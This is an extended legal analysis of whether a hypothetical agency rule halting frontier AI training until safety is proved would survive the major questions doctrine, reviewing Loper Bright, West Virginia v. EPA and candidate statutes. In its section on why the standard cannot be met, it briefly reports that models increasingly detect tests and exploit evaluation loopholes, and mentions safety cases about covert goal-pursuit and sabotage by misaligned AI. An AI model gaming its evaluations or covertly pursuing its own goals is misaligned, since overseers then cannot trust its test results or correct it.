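# Whether an agency safety standard that halts frontier AI training would survive the major questions doctrine

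## The hypothetical standard and the law needed to judge it

The major questions doctrine is a rule of United States law that requires a federal agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance to show clear congressional authorization, meaning statutory text that plainly grants the power. Between 2021 and 2023, the Supreme Court used the doctrine against a federal ban on evictions, a COVID-19 vaccine mandate, a plan to move electricity generation away from coal and natural gas, and the forgiveness of student loans (Capozzi, 2025, *In Defense of the Major Questions Doctrine*).

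No court has applied the major questions doctrine to a rule about training AI models. Suppose a federal agency forbade developers to begin any large training run (the computation that produces a new model) until they had proved that the model would be safe. No one can currently prove that, so the rule would in effect halt the training of frontier models, the most capable ones. Whether the rule survived a lawsuit would depend heavily on the statute the agency relied on to issue it.

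### How an agency gets its power, and how it loses in court

A federal agency has no lawmaking power of its own, so every agency rule with the force of law must rest on a grant of rulemaking authority from Congress. Lawyers call the act that contains the grant the enabling statute. Nobody disputes this requirement, and Levin (2024) accepts it even while attacking the major questions doctrine at length in *The Major Questions Doctrine*.

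Congress gives some agencies much more power than others. It lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keep a new drug off the market until the maker has shown that it is safe and effective. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may set technology standards, but Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks that AI regulation would face, that its statute gives it no authority to enforce them or to penalize anyone who departs from them. If NIST issued a binding halt on AI training, a judge could therefore strike it down without relying on any special doctrine, such as the major questions doctrine.

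The Administrative Procedure Act, passed in 1946, sets out how an agency uses its power to make rules. Ordinarily the agency publishes a draft, takes written comments from the public, responds to the important ones and then publishes a final version. A White House office reviews significant rules along the way. The act exempts some rules from public comment, including those about military or foreign affairs functions and those issued in an emergency. Mark and Scher think that an AI rule might fit one of these exemptions. They also doubt that the ordinary process can keep up with AI, since an agency's criteria could go out of date while it was still writing them.

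Once the rule is final, a developer can sue in federal court to have it set aside. It might argue that the agency skipped a step in the procedure, that the rule is "arbitrary and capricious", or that Congress never gave the agency this power. "Arbitrary and capricious" is the act's term for bad reasoning, as when an agency ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that its own evidence contradicts. The argument about power is the most damaging, because an agency can correct bad reasoning by gathering a better record and trying again, but it has to go back to Congress if it lacks authority.

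For forty years, judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute under a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading for themselves.

### The doctrine as two questions

In big cases the major questions doctrine demands something more than the best reading. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress on law and policy, describes the doctrine in two parts, and a judge can take them as two questions:

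1. Does the agency claim a power of vast economic and political significance?
2. If so, has Congress clearly given the agency that power?

An agency fails the test only if the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no. If the power is not major, the doctrine does not apply, and the court decides the case by finding the best reading of the statute, as it ordinarily would. If the power is major, the agency can offer a plausible reading of its statute and still lose.

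In 2022, the Supreme Court refused to read a workplace-safety statute as giving a federal agency the power to impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million Americans. The statute authorized the agency to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions", and the ordinary meaning of those words supported the agency, since a workplace with fewer infections is safer. Chief Justice Roberts listed the case among the major questions doctrine's precedents in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which struck down the President's emergency tariffs.

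According to Levin, the early major questions cases only withheld *Chevron* deference from agencies on very important questions, so judges decided those questions more independently. The Court later turned the doctrine into a presumption against the agency. Now that the Court has overruled *Chevron*, only the presumption still matters.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Major Questions Doctrine*, the Court has not clearly explained when an agency's action is significant enough to trigger the doctrine, and it has not specified what Congress must enact to make an authorization clear. Levin regards this vagueness as a reason to apply the doctrine narrowly. Capozzi thinks judges can work out its limits case by case, as they have with much else in the common law.

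The most usable formula so far comes from an opinion that Justice Kavanaugh wrote alone in 2019, which Capozzi quotes. Under it, Congress can give an agency authority over a major policy question in two ways. Congress can "expressly and specifically" decide the question itself and leave the agency to regulate and enforce, or it can expressly and specifically authorize the agency to decide the question as well. The formula binds no court, but it is useful for sorting statutes by whether Congress made the major choice or delegated it to the agency.

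Either way, the doctrine restrains the executive branch. It governs how judges read the powers that Congress has delegated, so it does not apply to a law in which Congress itself forbids something. It also does not apply to state legislatures, because their power does not come from Congress. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. A developer would need some other ground to challenge those laws. Congress could also displace them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft that would override state AI laws.

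### The text of the training standard

The hypothetical rule, called the training standard from here on, could be quite short:

> (a) No person shall begin a training run above the computing threshold until the Agency has found in writing that the developer has proved that the resulting model will be safe.
>
> (b) A model is safe if neither its own conduct nor any person's use of it will cause catastrophic harm.
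>
> (c) The developer bears the burden of proof. If the evidence leaves substantial doubt, the Agency shall withhold its finding.

Paragraph (a) makes this an affirmative safety standard, a rule that forbids an activity until the person who wants to do it has shown that it is safe. Many other rules leave people free to act until a regulator shows danger, but requiring proof of safety first is also an established approach. Mark and Scher call the wider family "approval regulation", and their models for it are the FDA's review of drugs, the certification of aircraft designs and the licensing of nuclear reactors. Their analysis covers government approval requirements at the training stage as well as at release.

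The threshold doesn't need an exact number, as long as it covers the next generation of frontier models. Regulators already use the amount of computation in a training run to decide which developers must manage risks. This method is becoming less effective because developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computation when it answers. But that matters more to the rule's designers than to a judge deciding whether the agency had the power to issue it.

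Paragraph (c) matters most in practice. It turns doubt into refusal.

An agency could issue this text under three kinds of law, and Congress could also act without an agency:

1. In the existing-statute version, the agency relies on a law already in force that does not mention AI training. One candidate is the Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over industrial supply for national defense.
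2. In the general-safety version, Congress passes a new law with a broad instruction, such as "The Agency shall issue standards to ensure that advanced AI is safe." A halt appears nowhere in it.
3. In the express-halt version, the new law is blunt: "The Agency shall prohibit training above the threshold until the developer has proved the model safe, even if no developer can do so."
4. In the congressional ban, Congress writes "No person shall conduct a training run above the threshold" and leaves no finding about safety for an agency to make.

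In all four cases the developer may not start the run, at least at first, but the cases differ in who chose that result. In the existing-statute version, the agency chose it, using words that an earlier Congress wrote for some other purpose. In the general-safety version, Congress chose the goal, and the agency decided that the goal required a standard nobody could meet. The express-halt version looks like the first of Kavanaugh's two routes, since Congress has decided the large question and the agency applies that decision to each run. A congressional ban involves no claim of agency power for a court to test under the doctrine.

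### Why nobody can meet the standard now

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, that computer scientists cannot yet provide "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. They also found that reliable safety testing has become harder, because models more often tell a test apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. When Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, revised its safety policy in February, it wrote that the science of evaluation is not developed enough for "dispositive answers". Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, though the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible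 Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), warns that the company "cannot make guarantees" about a technology that may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. In December its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still wrote of "our uncertainties about alignment", the work of making AI systems act as people intend. These difficulties arise with models that already exist. Paragraph (a) demands proof before training, and Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. Because the developer bears the burden of proof, the agency would have to refuse every application, and the training standard would work as a de facto halt, meaning a stop that follows because nobody can meet the rule's condition.

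A serious reply is that the halt comes entirely from the word "proved", and that a sensible agency would ask for less. Drug regulators do not insist on certainty, and they approve medicines with known side effects. An AI agency could likewise accept a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system falls within an acceptable bound. Developers have begun to write safety cases, including one from Google DeepMind arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that several leading developers refer to safety cases in their risk frameworks, although few have adopted them. Anthropic's July policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety and that third parties judge it. The company expects to keep meeting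 this recommendation for the risk of sabotage by misaligned AI.

The proposals before Congress also suggest a standard that developers could meet. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that senators were debating in September 2026 whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The same month, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and evaluation gates before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI probably would not have asked for gates it expected never to pass.

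So a modest standard would probably not halt training, or would halt it only briefly. It would also be a different rule. OpenAI's gates apply before deployment, when there is a finished model to test, and "reasonable steps" describes a developer's conduct, which an agency can check without knowing what the model will do. Even the DeepMind safety case, a careful argument about an existing model, falls well short of paragraph (a). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the case for its clarity but finds problems that materially affect its use in decisions. The case never defines "severe harm", and it assumes that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause it. As a counterexample, the six reviewers cite the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without any stealth.

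Experts disagree about how strict an agency's standard should be. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, expected significant disagreement about what makes a safety case adequate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities must advance more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up, but he believes developers can build AI safely and opposes a pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. An agency that agreed with Amodei could write a standard that developers would pass, while one that agreed with Lifland could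 use almost the same wording and stop frontier training for years.

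## Which existing statutes an agency could use, and how courts now read them

If an agency relies on an existing statute, and the best reading of that statute gives it no power to stop a training run, the agency loses before a judge reaches the major questions doctrine. Most candidate statutes probably fail this test, although a few come closer to granting that power than their titles suggest.

### Reading a statute after *Loper Bright*

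The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) arose from a federal agency's requirement that some fishing boats pay for the monitors they carried. The statute did not clearly specify who should pay, and the lower courts applied *Chevron* and ruled for the agency.

Under *Chevron*, a judge first asked whether Congress had "directly spoken to the precise question at issue". If it had, that settled the case. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any "permissible" reading the agency offered, even one the judge would not have chosen. In the 1984 case, the Court deferred to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had let states treat all the polluting devices in a plant as a single "stationary source". A later administration could switch to another permissible reading, and judges would have to accept that one too.

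Six justices overruled *Chevron*, relying on the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 706 of the act requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The same section requires judges to defer to an agency's policy choices and findings of fact, and Chief Justice Roberts found it significant that Congress included no similar requirement for questions of law. He reasoned that every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it, and that any other reading is "not permissible."

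The end of *Chevron* deference affects the training standard less than it affects smaller disputes, such as whether a modified copy of an old model counts as a new one. *Chevron* already had an exception for major questions, so an agency claiming power over frontier AI might well have received no deference even in 2023.

Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.*, a 1944 decision that *Loper Bright* left standing, courts still weigh an agency's reading of a statute according to how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how well it reasoned, and how consistently it has held that view. A reading that dates from the statute's passage is especially useful. Legal Planet's *Understanding Loper* (2024) argues that *Skidmore* now governs every statute in which Congress did not delegate the question to the agency, and that judges should also give the agency's view some weight when deciding whether Congress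 delegated the question at all.

That seems right as a reading of *Loper Bright*, but it would not help much if the agency relied on an existing statute. An agency announcing in 2027 that a law from 1950 covers AI training could not claim that its reading was longstanding or consistent. Its factual judgments would carry more weight, since Roberts wrote that an agency's reading can be especially informative when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. A judge might well accept an agency's view that no current test can show a model to be safe, but the agency would still need a statute that lets it act on that view.

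Congress can also delegate a decision outright, and *Loper Bright* requires judges to respect that choice within constitutional limits. Roberts described three ways Congress does it:

1. Congress can tell the agency to define a term. One nuclear safety law requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and it leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase.
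2. Congress can set up a scheme and have the agency "fill up the details", a phrase from an 1825 case.
3. Congress can use a flexible word, such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The EPA, for example, must regulate certain power plants if it finds regulation "appropriate and necessary".

In all of these cases, the judge still decides the limits of the delegated power and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. Those limits matter for the several old statutes surveyed below that contain flexible words. A word like "appropriate" may let an agency decide when to use a power or how far to take it, but it does not give the agency a different power.

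### Justice Kagan's AI statute

The justices had already discussed AI in January 2024, at oral argument in the companion case, *Relentless v. Department of Commerce* (2024). Justice Kagan asked the fishing company's lawyer, Roman Martinez, to imagine that Congress had passed a large AI bill. The bill would contain "all kinds of delegations" to agencies, but also gaps that nobody intended, because Congress "can hardly see a week in the future" on this subject. She asked whether Congress would want judges or an agency to fill those gaps once the normal techniques of interpretation had run out.

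Kagan favored the agency because its staff would know about AI and report to an elected president, while judges "don't even know what the questions are". Martinez replied that Congress has to set the rules for AI itself, though it can delegate some policy choices, and that courts must interpret the law once it is written.

The Court adopted Martinez's position five months later, and Kagan dissented. If Congress passed the imagined bill today, an agency would still decide the questions the bill expressly delegated to it, but courts would decide the ones the bill left open. Suppose the bill required approval for every "training run" without defining the term, and a developer trained an existing model further, using a tenth of the original computation. A judge would have to decide whether that was a new run, perhaps years later, with the agency's opinion as one input. If the bill instead read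 "training run, as the Agency defines it by regulation", the agency would decide, and the judge would check only that the definition stayed within the authority Congress gave it and rested on sound reasoning.

So Kagan's problem is partly one of drafting, as Justice Kavanaugh pointed out at the same argument. Congress often lets an agency set "reasonable" or "appropriate" limits, and Kavanaugh thought such words allow the agency to respond to conditions five or ten years later without going back to Congress. Martinez agreed. But Congress has to foresee where it will need flexible wording, and Kagan worried that with AI it won't.

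Kagan also asked whether Congress could restore *Chevron* by statute. Martinez thought not, arguing that Congress cannot tell courts how to interpret the law. The Court did not have to settle the question because it based its decision on the Administrative Procedure Act.

None of this is enough to support a very large claim of agency power. In *Loper Bright*, Roberts repeated that Congress rarely grants extraordinary authority through "modest words" or "vague terms".

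### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the obvious statute to consider first, because one administration has already used it on frontier AI. The act has always had an expiry date, and last December Congress moved that date to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap bill, whose text the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published, keeps the act in force until December 11. The President signed it in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The act also lapsed for part of October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A training standard that rested on the act could lose its legal basis whenever Congress failed to extend it in time.

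The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the main powers in the Defense Production Act (DPA). Title I lets the President make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III lets the President offer companies financial incentives to expand production.

An agency's best text is in Title I, which also authorizes the President "to allocate materials, services, and facilities" as the President deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". A data center is a facility, and preventing an AI catastrophe might qualify as national defense because the act's definition includes protecting critical infrastructure. Under Commerce Department regulations, an allocation order can require a company to stop producing an item, or can prohibit the use of selected facilities. In 1950, officials used the new act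 to forbid the construction of bowling alleys and other places of amusement.

This argument probably fails, though it is stronger than one might expect from a law about military supply. To allocate something is to divide a limited supply among competing uses. The government stopped the construction of bowling alleys because it wanted the building materials for defense. The training standard would not direct any chips to defense contractors, and the agency would let a developer it turned down use the same chips to run its existing models for customers. The agency wants to prevent the creation of a dangerous product, which "allocate" does not naturally describe.

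The rest of the act supports the narrower reading. The President can use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to defense. The original act also had harsher powers, including one to requisition property, but Congress let them expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense recounts. The act's section on foreign investment explicitly lets the President "suspend or prohibit" a foreign takeover that threatens national security, but Congress put no comparable words in the act about what an American company may develop at home.

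Recent uses of the Defense Production Act have stretched it, but not in a way that would help an agency halt AI training. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes how the Trump administration has used a $1 billion fund for a gas pipeline, power lines and coal plants, after presidential findings that such infrastructure is critical to defense. An agency could cite these findings to show how broadly presidents read "national defense". But the government was paying companies to build things, and a broad reading of the act's purpose does not give an agency the power to stop them.

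The Defense Production Act's clearest use for AI is gathering information. Title VII lets the President "require such reports" as are necessary or appropriate to administer the act. President Biden relied on it in Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, which told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" the most capable models, including information about their training, security and safety test results. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that until the department wrote its own definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

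The duty thus began at about the same point as paragraph (a) of the training standard would, when a developer plans a run above a computing threshold. But the developer only had to report its plans and could then proceed without government approval. Commerce proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

### Emergency powers and export controls

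The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, unlike the Defense Production Act, includes a power to prohibit. As the Supreme Court set out in *Learning Resources*, a President who has declared an emergency may "regulate", "direct and compel", or "prevent or prohibit" a long list of dealings. The government lost that case because the statute does not list tariffs. A halt to training would not face this problem because it is a prohibition.

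The President may prohibit only dealings that involve "property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest", and the threat must come largely from abroad. The Court read each verb in the statute as a tool for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An American company training a model on its own computers in Texas is not obviously a foreign actor or a domestic actor engaged in foreign commerce.

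A lawyer could still try to find a foreign interest, since large AI companies have foreign investors and Treasury's sanctions regulations define an interest in property very broadly, as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". But a foreign fund that owns shares in an American developer has an interest in the shares, and it is much harder to argue that the fund has an interest in every computer the company owns. If the argument did work, the halt would apply only to developers with foreign shareholders, which is a strange result for a safety rule.

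The requirement of a foreign threat is no easier to meet. The President could point to foreign spies who might steal a model, or foreign criminals who might misuse it. But the training standard is also meant to prevent harm from the model's own conduct, and that danger would begin in the American data center. In September 2025, Mark and Scher left open the possibility that emergency powers might allow the government to restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. An order against a foreign-controlled developer would fit the statute fairly well, as would an order against foreign customers who rent American computers. Executive Order 14110 used emergency powers in roughly the second way, directing Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who trained large models on their machines.

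Export control law has a similar limit. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides that the President "shall control" the "export, reexport, and in-country transfer" of sensitive items, and it defines in-country transfers as those within a foreign country. The act plainly covers a finished model that crosses the border. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most advanced closed models, and in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Neither step affected anyone's freedom to train a model in the United States and keep it there.

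Two parts of the act do apply to activity within the United States. One treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, so a strict licensing policy could disrupt a training run by limiting who may work on it. But a developer could continue the run with staff who need no license.

The act also lets the President control "the activities of United States persons, wherever located", when these relate to specific nuclear explosive devices, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. An agency could argue that training a model able to help design a pathogen is an activity relating to biological weapons. That argument might succeed for a model being built for a weapons program, but for a general model it reads "relating to" too broadly. The same model would help with vaccines, tax returns and poetry, and a reading that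 covered it would also cover much of university biology.

A developer might find this statute harder to fight in court than the others, however, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including section 706, on which *Loper Bright* rests. During the *Relentless* argument, Martinez warned the justices that a decision based only on the act might leave "lingering uncertainty" about deference where section 706 does not apply. A developer would probably have to argue that the agency had acted wholly outside its powers, a claim that judges accept less readily. It would still have a good chance, given the statute's wording.

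### Consumer protection and product safety

The other two candidates are domestic laws, so they do not raise the same problem with borders. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and empowers and directs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to "prevent" companies from using them. It plainly covers a developer that lies about its safety testing. It can also reach a model that has already been trained. The FTC has made companies delete algorithms built with improperly obtained personal data, as it did with the photo app Everalbum in 2021.

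To stop the training of a dangerous model under section 5, the FTC would have to prove that the training is "unfair". Under the definition Congress enacted in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause "substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Doubt therefore favors the developer, the reverse of the rule in paragraph (c) of the training standard. An agency whose main finding is that nobody knows whether a model will be safe has not shown that the model is likely to injure anyone.

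The FTC's power to write rules has a second limit. The agency must define unfair practices "with specificity" and have reason to believe they are prevalent. Training frontier models is prevalent among frontier developers, but injuries on the scale the training standard is meant to prevent have not happened, and the standard's purpose is to act before they do.

The Consumer Product Safety Act contains the clearest power to ban a product. The Consumer Product Safety Commission may issue a rule "declaring such product a banned hazardous product", after which nobody may sell the product or manufacture it for sale. The Commission must first find that no feasible safety standard would adequately protect the public from an unreasonable risk of injury. The impossibility of proving safety would help the government, because the lack of a workable standard is part of the case for a ban.

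The statute's "product" and "risk" requirements would both be hard to meet. A consumer product is an "article" that companies make or distribute for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation or otherwise. A chatbot app might count, though it is far from settled that software by itself is an article. A model that a developer trains for its own research, or sells only to businesses and the military, almost certainly would not. The Commission must also find that the product is or will be in commerce, and before training the product is only planned. Finally, the Commission needs substantial evidence that the risk exists. Like the FTC, it would have to prove danger, but the training standard is meant for cases where neither danger nor safety can be proved.

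Mark and Scher also concluded that Congress would need to pass new legislation before agencies could require approval for AI models. Senators seem to agree, judging by draft bills that would give federal officials such powers. A prominent federal action against a frontier developer in 2026 relied instead on the government's power as a customer. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under a procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after the company refused to let the government use its models for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic sued, alleging retaliation for protected speech, and Parloff (2026) followed the July hearing in San Francisco's federal district court. Even if the courts uphold the designation, the statute concerns what the military buys and from whom, so it doesn't let the Pentagon decide whether Anthropic may train its next model.

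### Agencies that disclaim their own power

A future administration might still try one of these readings. Its chances would be worse if an earlier administration had formally declared that the statute grants no such power, and agencies have recently been making such declarations.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks Lasting Deregulation by Disavowing Agency Authority* (2025) describes two agencies that invoked the major questions doctrine against their own authority. An executive order of February 2025 had told every agency to look for rules that lacked clear statutory authority. The EPA proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the basis for its limits on those gases, partly because, it said, Congress had not clearly authorized it to decide such a significant question. It made the withdrawal final in February 2026. The Occupational Safety and Health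 Administration (OSHA) proposed to exclude risks inherent in sports and entertainment jobs from the "general duty clause", which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized serious hazards. It doubted that Congress had clearly authorized it to regulate "America's sports and entertainment behemoth".

It is easier for an agency to drop a rule for lack of authority than for policy reasons, which require it to compile evidence and answer objections. To drop a rule for lack of authority, Daniel Deacon of the University of Michigan told Bloomberg Government, "all you need is a couple of lawyers in a room."

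An agency's past denial that it has a power can hurt a later claim to that power. Under *Skidmore*, a reading that the agency once rejected carries little weight. Under the major questions doctrine, judges are already suspicious when an agency claims to have discovered a power after decades, and an official denial makes the claim look worse. In 2000, the Supreme Court rejected the Food and Drug Administration's claim of authority over tobacco and counted the agency's earlier denials against it.

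The most lasting harm comes if someone challenges the disclaimer and the agency wins, because the court will then have decided what the statute means. Under *Chevron*, a later administration could often return to the broader reading. Justice Gorsuch complained during the *Relentless* argument that successive administrations had reversed the broadband rules this way. After *Loper Bright*, the statute has one best meaning, and the court's reading binds the next administration unless Congress amends the law or a higher court disagrees. Seth Davis of the University of California, Berkeley, described the strategy to Bloomberg Government as an attempt to "entrench" deregulation.

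Disclaiming a power can also backfire, because courts do not have to defer to an agency that reads its powers too narrowly or too broadly. Richard Revesz of New York University, who oversaw federal regulation under President Biden, called the EPA's use of the major questions doctrine "preposterous", since the agency had made its 2009 finding after the Supreme Court told it to consider the question. If a court agreed with Revesz, its ruling would set a precedent confirming the power the EPA wanted to give up.

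For AI, it matters whether an administration disclaimed legal authority or only rejected a policy. When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, his stated objection was to its policy, so a later president could revive the reporting duty under the Defense Production Act without contradicting any official legal position. The FTC went a little further in December 2025, when it set aside its own order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, partly because it had concluded that the original complaint did not establish a violation of section 5. That decision concerned fake product reviews, which are far removed from frontier training, but a developer's lawyers would certainly quote it if a later FTC claimed that section 5 let it stop companies from building dangerous models.

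## Whether courts look at a rule's wording, its effect or the power it claims

Suppose an agency has plausible statutory support for the training standard. A developer sues, and the judge has to decide whether the agency is claiming a power of vast economic and political significance. The agency argues that the rule only sets a condition, because any developer may train any model after proving that it will be safe. The developer replies that nobody can prove this, so the rule stops training. Both descriptions are accurate, and much depends on which one the judge adopts.

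A judge could look at the rule's wording to see whether it forbids an activity or only attaches a condition to it. Under an effect test, the judge would look at what the rule would do to the industry. Under a power test, the judge would look at the authority an agency must have to issue the rule, including what else the agency could later do with that authority. The Supreme Court has never set out the choice in these terms, and its opinions usually mix the tests. But the tests conflict in a few cases, and the results in those cases are informative.

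### How the Clean Power Plan worked

In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Supreme Court (2022) reviewed the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 rule meant to cut carbon dioxide from existing power plants. The EPA relied on section 111 of the Clean Air Act, under which it sets emission limits in three steps. First, it identifies the "best system of emission reduction" that has been "adequately demonstrated", taking cost and energy needs into account. It then calculates how far a plant could cut its emissions by applying that system, and finally sets the limit at that level. Plant operators can generally choose how to meet the limit.

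For coal plants, the EPA's "best system" combined three measures:

1. Coal plants would burn their coal more efficiently.
2. Gas plants would take over some of the electricity generation from coal plants.
3. Wind, solar and other low-carbon sources would take over some generation from both coal and gas.

Only the first measure resembled what the EPA had required under this section before, and it would achieve little because coal plants already ran close to their best efficiency. Most of the reductions would come from the other two, which the agency called generation shifting. An operator could contribute by running its coal plant less, by building or investing in cleaner plants, or by buying credits from companies that had cut their emissions.

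The EPA projected that coal could fall from 38% of national electricity generation in 2014 to 27% in 2030. It turned its projections into numerical limits so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them just by operating more cleanly. These limits were stricter than those it published at the same time for new plants.

Six justices held that the EPA was claiming a major power without clear authorization, even though a test based on the rule's wording would have favored the agency. The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set emission limits, and the rule consisted of emission limits and did not order any plant to close.

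Chief Justice Roberts focused on the kind of decision the EPA had made. Its earlier rules had required each plant to run as cleanly as it could, but now the agency claimed authority to decide how much of the country's electricity should come from coal. Roberts reasoned that an agency with that authority could go further next time and force coal plants "to cease making power altogether".

The government replied that the statute limited how far the EPA could go, because the agency had to keep costs reasonable and the grid reliable. Roberts thought these limits showed how broad the claimed power was more than they restricted it, because the EPA alone would decide how high energy prices could rise before they became unreasonable.

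The Court held only that the "best system" in the Clean Power Plan went beyond section 111(d), which covers existing plants. It left open whether the EPA must always limit itself to measures at individual plants. Adler wrote in *West Virginia v. EPA*, an essay for the Cato Institute, that the agency kept its authority to regulate greenhouse gases but could not redesign the scope of that authority.

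### A major question without a measurable effect

The Clean Power Plan never took effect. The Supreme Court suspended it in 2016 while lawsuits were pending, the Trump administration repealed it in 2019, and the Biden administration planned to write a new rule instead of reviving it. By then the power industry had beaten the plan's nationwide emissions target, as Justice Kagan pointed out in her dissent. It had done so mainly through generation shifting, for commercial reasons. When the Trump administration repealed the plan, it said that keeping the plan would probably make no difference.

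The Supreme Court treated the case as major, although the EPA should have won easily if that depended on the rule's actual effect. Chief Justice Roberts wrote only that the projections "were never tested".

The Court did consider the rule's effects. Roberts cited the EPA's own modeling from 2015, which predicted billions of dollars in compliance costs, the retirement of dozens of coal plants and the loss of tens of thousands of jobs. He treated these forecasts as evidence of how much authority the agency thought it had. That makes sense because courts often review a rule before anyone has to comply with it, and a judge reviewing the training standard would probably have only forecasts too. The agency would therefore gain little by arguing that developers were about to pause anyway, or that safety research might soon let them meet the standard.

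The tariff case, *Learning Resources*, points the same way. The government argued that the emergency powers act must cover tariffs because they are milder than the import bans it allows. Six Supreme Court justices answered that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree" from the powers Congress had listed. A 10% tariff usually hurts an importer much less than a ban does, but it is a tax, and taxing was a different power from any that Congress had granted in the act.

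That part of the opinion relied on ordinary statutory interpretation. In the part that applied the major questions doctrine, Roberts wrote for only three justices, and he considered both the breadth of the President's claim and its enormous economic consequences. So the 2026 decision doesn't establish a test based only on the power claimed, though it does show that a milder effect won't rescue a government action that claims a kind of power the statute doesn't grant.

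### "Effectively cease to exist"

A footnote in *West Virginia* bears more directly on the training standard than anything in the main text. Kagan had argued that the EPA could reduce coal generation just as much by conventional means, such as requiring coal plants to burn natural gas. Roberts replied that the EPA had never ordered anything like that, "and we doubt it could". He wrote that section 111(d) lets the agency guide states in setting standards of performance for existing sources, but not direct those sources "to effectively cease to exist".

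The word "effectively" matters for the training standard because Roberts treated an order to switch fuels as the end of a coal plant, even though the order didn't tell the plant to close and it would still be standing afterwards. A developer would argue by analogy that a power to set standards for AI training does not include a power to end it with a standard nobody can meet.

The footnote's authority is limited because the Court only expressed doubt that the EPA could order a change of fuel, a question it did not need to decide. The footnote's reasoning also depends on the words "existing source", and the training standard leaves existing models alone, so a developer could keep selling every model it has already trained. Congress often gives regulators more control over new things than over existing ones, as it does with drugs, so a court might find the training standard less drastic in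 this respect than an order to shut down a working plant.

In the next footnote, the Supreme Court gave agencies some room. Kagan had argued that every rule for power plants changes the mix of energy sources. Roberts saw an "obvious difference" between a rule that incidentally reduces coal's market share and one that announces what the share must be and makes plants cut back to reach it. The agency would argue that the halt in training is incidental in this sense, because the standard aims at safety and sets no target for the number of training runs. That is probably its best argument under the decision, but its success depends on what "incidental" means when the rule protects people only by preventing the training of new models.

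### Kagan's argument from the text

The best case for judging a rule by its text is Justice Kagan's dissent, which Justices Breyer and Sotomayor joined. She compared what the rule requires with what the statute authorizes, reading the statute in context and with some common sense about how Congress delegates. She did not argue that an agency can make a rule lawful by wording it carefully, and few people seem to. An agency could require something impossible of every developer that applies, and on paper that would still be a condition.

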